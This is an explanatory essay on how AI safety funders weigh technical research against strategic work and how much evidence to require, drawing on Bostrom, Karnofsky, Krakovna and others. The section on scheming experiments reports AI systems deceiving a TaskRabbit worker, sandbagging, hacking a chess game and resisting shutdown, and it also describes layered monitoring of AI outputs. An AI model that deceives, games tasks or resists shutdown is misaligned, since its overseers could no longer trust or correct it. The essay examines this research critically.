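# Technical AI safety research or strategic work: how to choose when no one knows which problems will matter

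## Two separate choices: the kind of research and the standard of proof

There are two broad kinds of research on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Technical AI safety research uses methods, experiments and theory to try to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, and to detect when they do not. Strategic work examines how AI development may unfold, which problems will matter and which actions would help; it does not include lobbying or carrying out policy. Funders and researchers have to decide how much of each kind to support. Because they do not know which problems will turn out to be real, they also have to decide how much proof to require before a problem gets any money.

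A system for monitoring an AI model at work is a typical technical project. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), describes one. A classifier that needs little compute reads the model's output and passes the most suspicious cases to a slower check that needs more, such as a second AI model that reasons about them. Human auditors make the final check. An experimenter can measure how many harmful outputs get through and how much compute or human time each layer takes.

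The "Day After AGI" exercises at RAND, an American research institute, are an example of strategic work. In each two-hour session, policymakers, researchers and industry leaders play through a crisis that advanced AI has set off. Girven, a member of the team, counts 52 sessions across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) uses the sessions on one scenario to list capabilities that the US government could build, such as early-warning systems for biological threats. This work helps people decide what to prepare for, though it doesn't make any AI model safer by itself.

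Strategic work has no sharp boundaries. Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson, in an article for the research organisation Convergence, place it between research on values (what to aim for) and research on tactics (how to carry out an existing plan). They treat how to foster trust between the American and Chinese governments over AI as a tactical question, and whether competition between states deserves priority over other dangers as a strategic one.

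Funders face this choice when they divide a budget. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a large philanthropic funder. Research Connect's *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund* lists technical safety research, governance and policy work, and capacity building among the work its fund supports. Capacity building is close to field-building, which mainly aims to produce more capable people and institutions rather than a particular result. The funder's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, with a deadline in January 2026, offered typical grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year and listed strategic analysis alongside law, policy and international coordination. A "governance" budget is therefore a poor measure of spending on strategic work.

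Institutes face the same decision when they choose what kind of research to do. Rozendal and his co-authors wrote partly to explain why they were founding Convergence to do strategy research. For an individual, it is a choice of career, and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours lists technical safety research and AI governance and policy as different paths.

### Bostrom's recommendation of 2014

An early answer came in the last chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about machines far more intelligent than people. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, summarized the chapter's argument in *Superintelligence 29*. Bostrom argues that a discovery makes information available sooner. This matters a great deal for AI safety but hardly at all for many questions in mathematics and philosophy, which later people or machines will be better at answering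 anyway. Among the urgent tasks, Bostrom preferred projects that look good in many scenarios and under many moral views, and that achieve a lot for the effort they take.

Bostrom thought two objectives met those tests: strategic analysis and building capacity, meaning a capable body of supporters and donors who could respond to new information. He listed technical safety work after them, among other measures that might be cost-effective. One member of the reading group objected that preferring projects that are good in every scenario looks like plain dislike of ambiguity. The same reader allowed that the preference would make sense if people tend to overrate the benefits of their projects and underrate the harms, but Bostrom had not made that case.

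The reason he gave for putting analysis so high was that for many key parameters "we are radically uncertain even about their sign", as Rozendal and colleagues quote him. Sign uncertainty means not knowing whether a piece of work does good or harm on balance. The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before deciding, compared with deciding at once. It can be large when sign uncertainty is severe.

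The most valuable thing to learn would be a crucial consideration, a fact or argument that reverses a plan rather than just adjusting it. The EA Forum's *Crucial consideration* traces the idea to a 2007 article by Bostrom. *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (Bostrom, 2014) explains it with the example of a hiker who is fine-tuning a route and working out how much water to carry, then notices that the magnet in the compass has come loose, which makes all the earlier adjustments worthless.

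His longer example is whether to fund nanotechnology, where each new consideration reverses the answer. Nanotechnology promises better medicine and clean energy, which is a reason to fund it, but it could also produce new weapons, which is a reason not to. Someone will develop it anyway, and it is better for responsible people to do so than irresponsible ones, which favors funding. But the responsible people are already ahead, and extra money would only shorten the time to prepare, which counts against funding. Yet serious preparation begins only when a serious project does, and a project that starts early starts from a lower base and takes longer. Pushing for the project now would therefore leave more time to prepare. Superintelligent AI, if it came first, could remove the danger from nanotechnology, while nanotechnology could do little about the danger from AI, which is a reason to oppose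 the funding. But opposition would alienate the scientists whose cooperation matters, which is a reason to work with them instead.

The advice changes at every step, and Bostrom saw no clear reason to think the argument was finished. The example supports strategic work, since a funder who stopped early could have paid for the wrong thing. It also gives some reason to doubt that such work often settles questions.

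### Three unknowns that change which problem matters

Under ordinary uncertainty people can assign odds, but under deep uncertainty they cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the list of possible outcomes. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* adds disagreement about how the parts of the system affect one another and about how to value the results. Advanced AI meets all four conditions, and three of the unknowns directly affect where research money should go.

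The choice of research depends partly on when powerful AI arrives. Shah and colleagues are highly uncertain but find it plausible by 2030. They therefore favour safety measures that developers can add quickly to today's training methods over approaches with stronger theoretical guarantees that may not be ready in time. The date also affects how much safety work other people will do. *Strategic implications of AI scenarios*, a post on the Center on Long-Term Risk's blog, argues that on a long timeline, failures will become costly enough that customers or regulators will force industry to pay for safety. A small funder's technical grants would then add little. If AI comes soon, safety research will be more neglected and each contribution will count for more.

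That argument works best for legible problems, which company leaders and policymakers can readily see and understand. A long timeline does not guarantee that anyone will pay to solve illegible ones.

Another unknown is how people will build the technology. DeepMind assumes in its plans that developers will keep building frontier systems by scaling up learning and search. If a different approach replaces this one, Shah and his co-authors write, the laboratory will have to fundamentally rethink many of its plans. Much technical work also addresses the control problem, which is how to make a superintelligent system act in accordance with human values. But CLR's post points out that superintelligence might be spread across many systems, much as an economy is spread across many firms. There would then be no single agent to control, and the problem would not arise in its usual form.

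Who controls AI also matters. In its defences against misuse, DeepMind assumes that dangerous capabilities will appear in models from a few central developers, who can restrict access. If such capabilities came from combining parts that anyone could reproduce, a bad actor could rebuild the safeguarded part without its safeguards. RAND researchers have examined how centralised or decentralised development of AGI might help or hurt the United States in eight long-run scenarios. Concentrated control is also risky, because an owner could use a perfectly obedient AI system to seize power. 80,000 Hours therefore lists extreme power concentration and power-seeking AI as separate problems, and better technical control over AI helps much less with the first.

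One response is to look for measures that work whatever happens. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, for example, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that US policy should avoid strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whichever course it takes, and keep as many options open as possible. A research funder can also build a portfolio of bets, chosen together so that some succeed under assumptions that would make others fail.

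### How much proof to require

The standard of proof is the evidence a funder requires that a problem is real, and that work on it will help, before paying for that work. A proposal can meet one of these requirements without meeting the other. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, thought that work on preventing AI from turning evil met neither. In an interview that *Superintelligence 29* reproduces, he compared it to combating overpopulation on Mars. He said the trouble might be hundreds of years away and that, in the meantime, "I don't know how to productively work on that".

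Shah and colleagues accept a lower standard of proof. For most risks of a new technology, they would release it in stages, watch for harm and then respond. They consider this inadequate for harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole, so research on those has to begin before clear evidence exists, and some of it will go into measures that prove infeasible or unnecessary. They call this the evidence dilemma. They respond by working now on risks from capabilities they can foresee and deferring more speculative risks, including the novel risks of superintelligence. Deferral is safe only if AI improves without large sudden jumps, as they assume it will, because researchers then have time to study a deferred risk once it comes into view. Someone who expects a jump has reason to start work on a risk with weaker evidence.

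Philosophers of science distinguish between accepting an idea, which means believing it, and pursuing it, which means working on it. Fischer (2026), in *Scientific Promise*, traces this distinction to Larry Laudan, who observed in 1977 that scientists often pursue theories less worthy of belief than their rivals. Pursuit may require less evidence than acceptance, and Fischer and *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (2025) add that it requires different kinds of reasons, such as what researchers might learn from the work.

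How much proof to ask for is a separate decision from what kind of research to fund, and all four combinations are possible.

- **Technical work, demanding standard.** DeepMind's agenda leans this way, despite its willingness to act early. It gives priority to areas that already have empirical support, along with areas that appear necessary for reducing risk.
- **Technical work, permissive standard.** The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tried to describe reasoning and decision-making in a complete, principled way, under the name of highly reliable agent design. This was a speculative programme, a line of research whose central assumptions nobody has tested and which may prove irrelevant. MIRI's models tend to assume, for instance, that advanced AI will act as a single agent.
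- **Strategic work, demanding standard.** An institute might collect incident reports from AI systems already in use, rank the harms by frequency and cost, and advise funders on which to tackle first.
- **Strategic work, permissive standard.** The search for crucial considerations belongs here. Rozendal and his co-authors, who want more strategy research, concede that its success is hard to predict beforehand.

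A single funder can also apply one standard to both kinds of research. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* announces grants for technical safety and governance, and warns that most will achieve little or nothing, so an occasional very large success has to make up for the rest.

In practice, the two choices affect each other. Technical teams can often support their claims with measurements from experiments. Strategic claims are harder to test, because no one can repeat the arrival of AGI to check a forecast, and a tabletop exercise shows how people behave in a game, which may differ from how they would act in reality. A funder who raises the standard of proof for all projects may well shift money toward technical work without intending to, and within technical work toward problems that today's models already display.

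## The case for requiring strong evidence first

A funder who asks for strong evidence may want up to four different things shown. Take scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Suppose a team wants money to build a detector for it. A demanding funder might ask the team to show that:

- the problem will arise, because future AI systems will scheme;
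- it will matter, because the scheming will do serious harm before anyone notices and corrects it;
- work now will help, because a detector built on today's models will still work on later and more dangerous ones;
- this team can do the work.

An experiment can show that a current model schemes without showing how much harm a later one would do, and a good publication record is evidence only about the team. But the grant achieves its purpose only if all four claims are true. A funder who gives each claim a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the project about a 24 percent chance of success.

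The essay *Shouldn't we spend money on AGI safety, just in case?* calls it highly unlikely that anyone will invent a dangerous AGI in the next decade, but still supports spending some money on the possibility, probably no more than the low millions of dollars at first. Researchers with academic credentials would use the money to study from scratch which technologies could lead to AGI, whether anyone can predict when, and whether the result would be dangerous. Funding would rise if evidence of danger built up. The essay models this approach on asteroid defence, where the largest project is a NASA telescope that will look for threatening asteroids.

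Most of those questions are strategic ones. A demanding standard can therefore lead to strategic work first, with technical projects waiting for its results.

The author also denies that precaution can justify a particular project. Someone could ask for $100,000 to study how the *Tao Te Ching* might reduce the risk from AGI, "just in case", and the funder would still need a reason to think the study would help. Early work may be useless even when the danger is real. If people in the 1890s had correctly feared that city-destroying bombs would one day go off by accident, they could have done almost nothing to prevent this, because they did not know how such bombs would work. The comparison works only if people today are equally ignorant about AGI. Shah and colleagues, who expect developers to keep scaling up current methods, would reject that premise.

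### Estimates that shrink on inspection

Peter Wildeford, then named Peter Hurford, made a broader case against speculative projects in *Why I'm skeptical about unproven causes (and you should be too)*. He was a member of the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways to do good. Wildeford (2013) agreed that the far future matters most and that people can influence it, but he doubted that they can do so reliably, and he named MIRI's work as one of his examples.

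Wildeford's main evidence came from charities whose estimated benefits did not hold up when checked. By one widely repeated estimate, treating worm infections cost $3.41 for each year of healthy life gained. The charity evaluator GiveWell found five errors in the spreadsheets behind it, and the corrected figure was $326.43. GiveWell had also ranked VillageReach as its top charity, estimating that it saved a life for under $1,000, but later was not sure that the charity had any effect. Wildeford argued that if estimates are this unreliable where people can collect data, estimates about human extinction should be worse. Experts tend to need feedback to judge well, and they tend to do badly when they have to predict changing situations without it.

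A generous safety margin doesn't solve this. Supporters of speculative causes sometimes say their estimates could be a thousand times too high and still justify the work. Wildeford answered with an example from the forecaster Nate Silver. The credit-rating agency Moody's raised its estimated chance of default on top-rated securities by 50 percent as a precaution, but defaults turned out to be about two hundred times more common than the rating agencies had claimed.

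He compared speculative giving to a $2 lottery ticket that might win $100, where the buyer knows only that the chance of winning is between 1 in 150 and 1 in 10. He found the bet unattractive. But someone who treats every chance in that range as equally likely should value the ticket at about $5.33 and buy it. Someone who refuses needs a reason to think the true odds are near the bottom of the range, or must dislike unknown odds for their own sake. The record of the health charities gives some reason to think the odds are that low, because impressive estimates usually fall. It doesn't show whether estimates for AI safety would fall below the value of the alternatives.

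Wildeford had always made an exception for giving in order to learn, and he widened it after long arguments with critics. He stopped requiring a cause to pass a fixed threshold of evidence. He decided that all his own donations should go towards finding out what works, and he accepted that organisations learn more from their ordinary activities than he had thought. He still expected estimates for speculative causes to drop a long way when examined closely.

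Ten years later his priorities were different. In *AMA*, an online question session, Wildeford (2023) described himself as "pretty focused on mitigating AI risk", which he considered urgent and large even compared with other threats to human survival, though he was still unsure how to compare causes. *Peter Wildeford*, a profile by the AI safety training programme MATS, lists him as head of policy at the AI Policy Network. He clearly changed his mind about AI, but he may not have lowered his standard of evidence, since someone who asked for proof in 2013 could have been persuaded by the much more capable AI systems of 2023. He didn't explain in the session whether his standard had changed.

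### Pulling weak estimates towards a prior

GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky gave the argument a mathematical form in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He noted that most people would trust a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging 5, because three reviews are weak evidence that a restaurant is so far above average. He argued that a funder should likewise adjust a rough estimate of a grant's value towards a prior, meaning what the funder would have believed without the estimate.

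If both the prior and the error in the estimate follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve), the adjusted value is an average of the two, with each weighted by its precision:

adjusted value = (m/s² + x/e²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/e²)

Here m is the mean of the prior and s is its standard deviation, a measure of spread. The estimate is x, and e is the standard deviation of its error. A more uncertain estimate has a larger e and counts for less.

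Karnofsky's illustration uses a prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an estimate of 10. If the error has a standard deviation of 3, the top of the formula is 0 + 10/9 and the bottom is 1 + 1/9, so the adjusted value is 1. Other error sizes give:

| Standard deviation of the error | Weight on the estimate | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 8 |
| 1 | 50% | 5 |
| 3 | 10% | 1 |
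| 10 | 1% | 0.1 |

The last row is Karnofsky's answer to people who say that even a tiny chance of saving humanity is worth paying for. If the error is as large as the estimate, a larger claim has a lower adjusted value. A claim of 10 falls to about 0.1, and a claim of 100 to about 0.01. A rough discount, such as assuming a 99.99 percent chance that the claim is wrong, can be far too small by comparison.

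A speculative grant can still be the better choice after its estimate is shrunk. Suppose the same money could buy something worth 0.5 elsewhere. With an error of 3, the grant's adjusted value is 1, which is a tenth of what its supporters claimed but still twice the value of the alternative. The grant becomes the worse choice only when the error exceeds about 4.4. A second estimate of 10, equally rough but with unrelated errors, would raise the adjusted value from 1 to about 1.8.

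The answer also depends heavily on the prior. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, the philosopher Toby Ord accepted that estimates need adjusting but objected to always using a normal prior. A normal prior with a standard deviation of 1 makes a true value of 10 practically impossible before anybody looks at the evidence. A prior that allows for a few projects being vastly better than the rest will shrink high estimates much less. Another reader, David Barry, took a charity that was supposed to save a life for $100 and assumed that it was in the top 5 percent. The typical charity would then save a life for about $4,500 if charities vary in cost-effectiveness by four orders of magnitude, but for about $260 if they vary by only one.

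GiveWell starts by assuming that an ordinary charity without strong evidence falls far short of what it promises. AI safety research has no obvious comparison group, so a funder's prior would depend on whether they compared it with charities, basic science or past warnings about new technologies. Karnofsky admitted that people can dispute any choice of comparison group, and he preferred to state his prior openly as an intuition. He later wrote for Open Philanthropy that his views on metrics and feedback had changed "fairly dramatically".

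### Probabilities with nothing behind them

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity are too unreliable to guide government policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash by counting earlier crashes, but there are no earlier cases of extinction by AI to count, and nothing similar enough to use instead. There is also no accepted theory for calculating the chance, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgment. A forecaster's good record on elections or wars is weak evidence of how well that person judges a rare event with no precedent.

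This is a strong objection to a funder who multiplies a 10 percent chance of extinction by the number of future lives and treats the product as a finding. It applies equally to a funder who assumes the chance is close to zero, since that figure has no better basis. Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about governments, which can impose heavy burdens on people who disagree with them. A research grant mostly costs the funder money, so weaker grounds may be enough to justify it.

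Funders can also pay people to criticise the reasoning behind the numbers, which costs much less than a large research programme. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel thought more effort should have gone into criticising the classic arguments for AI risk. A demanding funder could make such criticism a condition of any larger grant.

### Weak experiments on scheming

Experiments on real AI models may not offer much firmer evidence than personal judgment. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute reviewed the research on scheming up to mid-2025 and concluded that many of its methods were too weak to support strong claims either way.

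"Lessons from a Chimp" compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she saw a swan, and researchers collected impressive moments like this without working out how often they would happen by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded all the exchanges between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it. After he published, funders withdrew from ape language research as a whole.

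Summerfield and his co-authors make four complaints about the work on scheming, one of which is that much of the evidence is anecdotal. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker on TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a test meant to keep out bots. People who retell it rarely add that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

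Summerfield and colleagues also find that studies often lack a hypothesis and a proper control condition. In a well-known study of sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test, the researchers told or trained models to give wrong answers. The models did so, but one would also expect this if they were simply following instructions. In a study of cheating at chess, the researchers counted some unexpected moves as attempts to hack the game, although bad players make such moves too. Summerfield and colleagues accept that study's more striking result, that OpenAI's o3 model tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 percent of games.

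Critics object on theoretical grounds that nobody has settled what would count as scheming. Some experimenters tell a model to finish a task at all costs and also to shut itself down, then report that it sometimes resists shutdown. A model told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better might waver in the same way, but nobody would see that as a threat to humanity.

The last complaint is about exaggerated language. Researchers found that models can distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary conversations, and concluded that the models know when someone is testing them. Summerfield and his co-authors reply that a program can sort indoor photographs from outdoor ones without knowing whether its own computer is indoors.

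They think scheming is possible in principle, partly because developers often train systems on badly specified goals and the training data are full of human deceit. They want better experiments because they take the risk seriously, and a funder could act on the paper by paying for them. In the terms of the previous section, their criticisms are reasons not to accept that present models scheme, but much weaker reasons not to pursue the question. At least one of the studies they criticise was presented only as evidence that the behaviour can occur, and did not estimate how often it does.

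Some of the behaviour would be dangerous even under the more mundane explanation, because an AI agent that ignores a shutdown command is still running even if the cause is conflicting instructions. The explanation matters mainly for choosing a remedy. Clearer instructions might fix such a conflict but would do little about a system with hidden goals.

### Poor research that hides the good

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), thinks a weak project can do damage far beyond wasting its own grant. In a debate about public funding, he expected that if a government put $100 billion into alignment research, projects with only a nominal connection to the problem would soon make up more than 90 percent of the field.

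Wentworth argues that the typical researcher in a field, not the best ones, decides which ideas succeed. The best psychologists knew enough statistics to recognise bad studies, but the typical psychologist did not, so findings spread that other researchers could not reproduce. Once most people in a field do poor work, they set standards of success that poor work can meet, and then they advise on who gets the next grants. Good research may continue, but newcomers and outside funders can no longer find it. Wentworth compares this to a folk tale in which a farmer ties a ribbon round the tree where a leprechaun has buried gold, then returns with a shovel to find a ribbon on every tree in the forest.

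He thinks alignment is unusually vulnerable to this. Cancer research also contains a lot of waste, but clinical trials eventually show which treatments work. Alignment researchers have no comparable test of whether they are making progress.

One critic pointed out that machine learning is a huge field with a lot of public funding and still advances, helped by quick experimental feedback and conferences that reject most papers. The critic also credited France's many secure, publicly funded posts for its success in pure mathematics, where it has won 13 of 66 Fields Medals. Wentworth's own evidence consists of analogies with other sciences, and nobody in the exchange measured crowding in alignment. He conceded that a little poor research does hardly any harm as long as competent researchers can still do their work. He was also unsure whether even a flood of money would do net harm, leaving aside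 the risk that it would speed up AI development. His argument therefore applies to large, rapid increases in funding by people who cannot judge the work, and gives little reason to refuse a few small speculative grants.

He also does not want funders to insist on measurable results. He believes that the dangers people can see coming need the least research, and that a field that keeps to problems with good feedback will end up ignoring the worst ones. This is a serious problem for any demand for proof. The team with the scheming detector can measure how well it catches models that researchers have trained to deceive, but not how well it would catch a system that deceives in a way nobody has thought of, which is the case that matters most. If the funder pays only for what applicants can demonstrate, the money will go to the easier version of the problem.

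A funder who stopped requiring strong evidence would have to rely on judgment, which failed in Wildeford's examples. The funder can instead ask for proof where it is available. Before starting, a team can show that it is competent, uses control conditions and publishes its failures, even if nobody can yet show that the problem will arise. The funder can also give larger grants when the evidence is stronger, following one of Karnofsky's own rules: "The more action is asked of me, the more evidence I require."

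## The case for funding many plausible problems

Supporters of breadth would fund the scheming detector, along with several projects that rest on quite different assumptions, before anyone knows which problems are real.

### Working on an idea without believing it

Scientists often study ideas that they know are false. The Ising model of magnetism grossly misrepresents real magnets, yet physicists consider it well worth exploring, as Duerr and Fischer point out in *Rationally warranted promise* (2025). In their account, someone choosing a project should weigh what researchers might learn, and how likely they are to learn it, against the time, money and effort it will take. An idea is more worth pursuing if it might explain many separate facts, might suggest new questions or is easy to test. Ease of testing is a good reason to work on an idea, even though it is no reason to believe it.

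Some research is useful whatever it finds. Before physicists discovered the Higgs boson in 2012, they expected to learn a lot from looking for it at the Large Hadron Collider, whether or not it existed. The same can be partly true of a safety grant. If a detector trained on one family of models fails on another, the team has still learned something about whether work on today's models will help with later ones, which a demanding funder would want to know.

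Laudan proposed judging an idea's promise by how fast it was solving problems. Duerr and Fischer object that the rate depends partly on how many people are working on the idea. General relativity stagnated from about 1925 to 1955 and then revived, so a funder who followed Laudan's rule would have dropped it for decades. In AI safety, the same rule would steer money away from neglected problems.

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce treated the choice of what to investigate as an economic one. In *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903), he advised researchers to try a hypothesis that takes two or three days to test before one that takes a month, even if the quicker one seems much less likely. He distrusted judgments of likelihood, which he thought were mostly subjective. Funders can use his approach even if nobody can defend a probability of disaster from AI, because they can still compare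 the cost of two experiments.

In *On the Justification of Abduction*, Peirce used an example from the card game whist. With three rounds left, a player doesn't know where the other cards are. One lead will win if the cards lie in a certain way, and no lead will win if they don't, so the player should act as if they do. A safety researcher can similarly assume that a problem has the only kind of solution the researcher could find in time. But the whist player has only one lead that could win. If a dozen different assumptions each leave the researcher some way to succeed, this argument is no reason to choose one over another.

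People often confuse reasons to pursue a hypothesis with reasons to believe it. Cabrera finds this mistake on both sides of the string theory dispute, among critics who accuse the theory's supporters of betraying the scientific method and among defenders who want to widen that method. Nyrup argues that if a hypothesis would explain the facts well, that is mainly a reason to pursue it rather than to believe it. If scheming would explain some odd behaviour in today's models, that alone gives researchers a reason to investigate scheming.

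In their philosophical argument, Duerr and Fischer deliberately count only the benefits to knowledge, while a safety funder wants to prevent harm. A project can be excellent science and still do little to make AI safer.

### Covering different assumptions

Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, considered long-term safety research inherently speculative. She wanted teams to work under different assumptions so that some of those assumptions would probably turn out to be right. She also set out the assumptions on which researchers differed.

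They disagreed about how closely future AI would resemble today's. If general AI grows out of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, it should find cleverer ways to game its rewards than present systems do, and today's remedies should partly carry over. Researchers who expect this tend to experiment on current systems, while those who don't are more likely to reason from first principles or look for alternative designs. Krakovna added that experiments on current systems might teach general lessons even if future ones are different.

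Researchers also chose different levels of abstraction. To give an AI system human values, one team might write explicit ethical rules, while another might design a procedure for finding out what people value. Krakovna suggested combining them, using explicit rules for plain and stable preferences, such as breathable air, and the procedure for vague ones, such as fairness.

Researchers faced a similar choice between specifying a concept and having a system learn it from data. One group tried to define a "low-impact" AI by breaking the world down into about 20 billion variables. Another used human feedback to teach a system to do a backflip, which is hard to specify directly.

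Finally, an AI system might be a unified agent or a set of separately trained modules. In a modular system, some parts could check others. Krakovna thought too few people were working on such systems, or on less popular algorithms such as evolution strategies.

Her test for a line of research is whether it helps cover the range of reasonable assumptions. She used it to defend MIRI's controversial work, because no other group was exploring the same combination of assumptions. The test doesn't require those assumptions to be probable.

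A portfolio of this kind can only cover assumptions that somebody has thought of. Krakovna's examples of alternative algorithms came mostly from reinforcement learning, and she didn't mention language models, which soon became central to the field. She did tell researchers to look out for unknown unknowns. She also suggested that a funder could filter proposals for quality and then choose by lottery among those that pass. This may help because it gives a chance to good ideas that no reviewer would have ranked first.

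### Paying for many failures with a few successes

In 2016, five years after arguing for shrinking rough estimates, Karnofsky made a case for speculative grants, an approach he called hits-based giving. Writing for Open Philanthropy, he compared two $1 million grants, one certain to prevent 500 early deaths and the other with a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 and otherwise achieving nothing. He considered them equally promising, and he expected that in practice the best opportunities would often be risky.

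His main evidence was historical. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the farm research that many people credit with starting the Green Revolution. Katharine McCormick was, by Jonathan Eig's account, the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Karnofsky admitted that such stories might suffer from survivorship bias, since people remember the successes. He replied that these donors would have appeared on a short list of prominent philanthropists even before their gifts. But this is little evidence of how many grants failed for each success, and that ratio matters a great deal. In his example, the risky grant costs $2,000 per death prevented if it has a 10 percent chance of success, but $20,000 if the chance is 1 percent. *How many hits does hits-based giving get* proposed a study of the actual success rate.

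Karnofsky also argued against requiring strong evidence. Such evidence usually takes a long, well-funded effort to produce, so a funder who insists on it will mostly support ideas that others have already explored. He wouldn't defer to expert opinion either, but he would take it as a bad sign if no expert agreed with him.

Holden Karnofsky's two essays conflict less than they seem to. "Hits-based Giving" assumes that a few projects are vastly better than the rest, much as Toby Ord had argued in objecting to the bell curve in Karnofsky's 2011 essay.

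### Many causes of safety

The AI safety researchers Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside drew a similar conclusion from the study of complex systems, such as power grids and financial markets, whose many parts affect one another. Investigators of accidents in such systems used to trace a chain of events back to a root cause, but in many industries they now look for contributing factors. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson considers an organisation's safety culture the most important factor to fix.

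A technical method for making AI safe is then only one factor. The method also has to be affordable, the laboratory that builds the most advanced AI has to care enough to use it, and other developers have to adopt it. Hendrycks and Woodside multiply these factors together. Suppose researchers have an 80 percent chance of finding a method that works, and developers have a 10 percent chance of using it. The chance of success is 8 percent. Raising the researchers' chance to 90 percent increases this only to 9 percent, but raising the developers' chance to 20 percent doubles it to 16 percent. The *Conclusion* of Hendrycks's later textbook, the AI Safety Book, likewise describes AI safety as a problem that needs continuing, coordinated effort rather than a mathematical puzzle with a final solution.

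This breadth serves a different purpose from Krakovna's because Hendrycks and Woodside's factors are all needed, and failure in one can waste success in the others. Krakovna's projects are alternatives, so one success might be enough.

They recommend that the field as a whole make a few large bets and many small ones, though individual researchers can specialise. They cite reinforcement learning as an example of the danger of concentrating on one area. Safety researchers spent much of their effort on it because it seemed the more general framework, while most of the machine learning field was working on deep learning, which few safety researchers were studying.

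One reader objected to the comparison with financial investment. Investors diversify to make their returns steadier, and accept a lower average return to do so. Someone trying to prevent a catastrophe does not benefit from steadier returns and should put each extra researcher wherever that person reduces the risk most. If research helps only once it is complete, the best plan might be to put everyone on the approach most likely to matter. The reader still leaned toward diversity, because it would show which kinds of research were worth expanding. Most of this criticism does not undermine Krakovna's argument, since spreading work across alternatives can raise the chance that at least one of them succeeds.

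### How far experts disagree

Funders would have less reason to spread money widely if experts agreed on the most important problems. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate technical work on the reliability and security of AI. They received 53 responses between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents rated only the research areas they knew, from a list of 105.

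The raters scored each area from 1 to 5 on two statements: that solving its core challenges would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage), and that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues averaged the scores for the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on both statements. They also calculated the variance, which is larger when the scores are further apart.

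| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Average variance | Number of raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting unmeasured or hidden capabilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 0.29 | 16 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 0.47 | 9 |
| Data centre security | 4.14 | 3.43 | 2.21 | 7 |
| Tracing features and circuits inside models | 3.43 | 3.17 | 2.56 | 6–7 |
| Verifiable and robust AI designs | 3.92 | 3.33 | 2.80 | 12 |

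A variance of 2.80 means that marks typically fell about 1.7 points from the average, on a scale from 1 to 5. For verifiable designs, the 12 marks for importance must have included both a 1 and a 5. Experts agreed most about ways of evaluating and monitoring AI, and tended to disagree more about ways of building safety into it. A funder who waited for agreement would therefore fund more work on evaluation and monitoring than on making AI safe by design.

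The figures are rough. Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow had the highest overall score, but its perfect 5 for importance came from three people. All but one of the 53 respondents gave at least one area a 4 or higher on both questions, which O'Brien and colleagues took as a sign of broad optimism. But respondents chose areas in which they had expertise, and the survey was anonymous, so nobody could check whether they favoured their own work.

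Respondents also suggested 16 research directions that the list had missed. The survey deliberately left out governance and policy, so it can't help a funder choose between technical and strategic work. The results also omit methods for reducing the concentration of power through AI, because too few people rated them.

### When breadth fails

Almost anything can sound plausible to somebody. A study of how the *Tao Te Ching* might make AI safer would cover an assumption that no other project covers. The only basis for excluding it under Krakovna's test is the word "reasonable", which she doesn't define. If funders interpret that word loosely, they will attract the flood of nominal safety projects that Wentworth fears.

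Peirce distrusted likelihoods but made an exception for extreme cases. If a man claimed he could turn lead into gold, Peirce would tell him, "My dear sir, I haven't time to make gold." Duerr and Fischer leave harder cases to competent scientists, who must judge consistently. A reviewer who rejects one proposal because it is hard to test should not excuse the same fault in another. Duerr and Fischer accept that reasonable experts may still disagree, so their standard can exclude the worst proposals without producing a single ranking of the rest.

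A broad set of projects can also fail together. If ten projects each have an independent 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 percent. If all ten depend on the same assumption, which has a 10 percent chance of being true, that chance is at most 10 percent. Variety of subject matter is a poor guide to whether projects share an assumption. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* reports that peer-reviewed AI safety papers published up to November 2023 covered a very diverse set of risks, but papers on different risks may still assume the same kind of AI.

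MIRI once planned to pursue several directions together, partly as a hedge in case some of the problems proved unsolvable. Krakovna said that MIRI's more theoretical work assumed a single unified agent. If every direction shared that assumption, the hedge would give no protection if AI turned out to be built from many modules.

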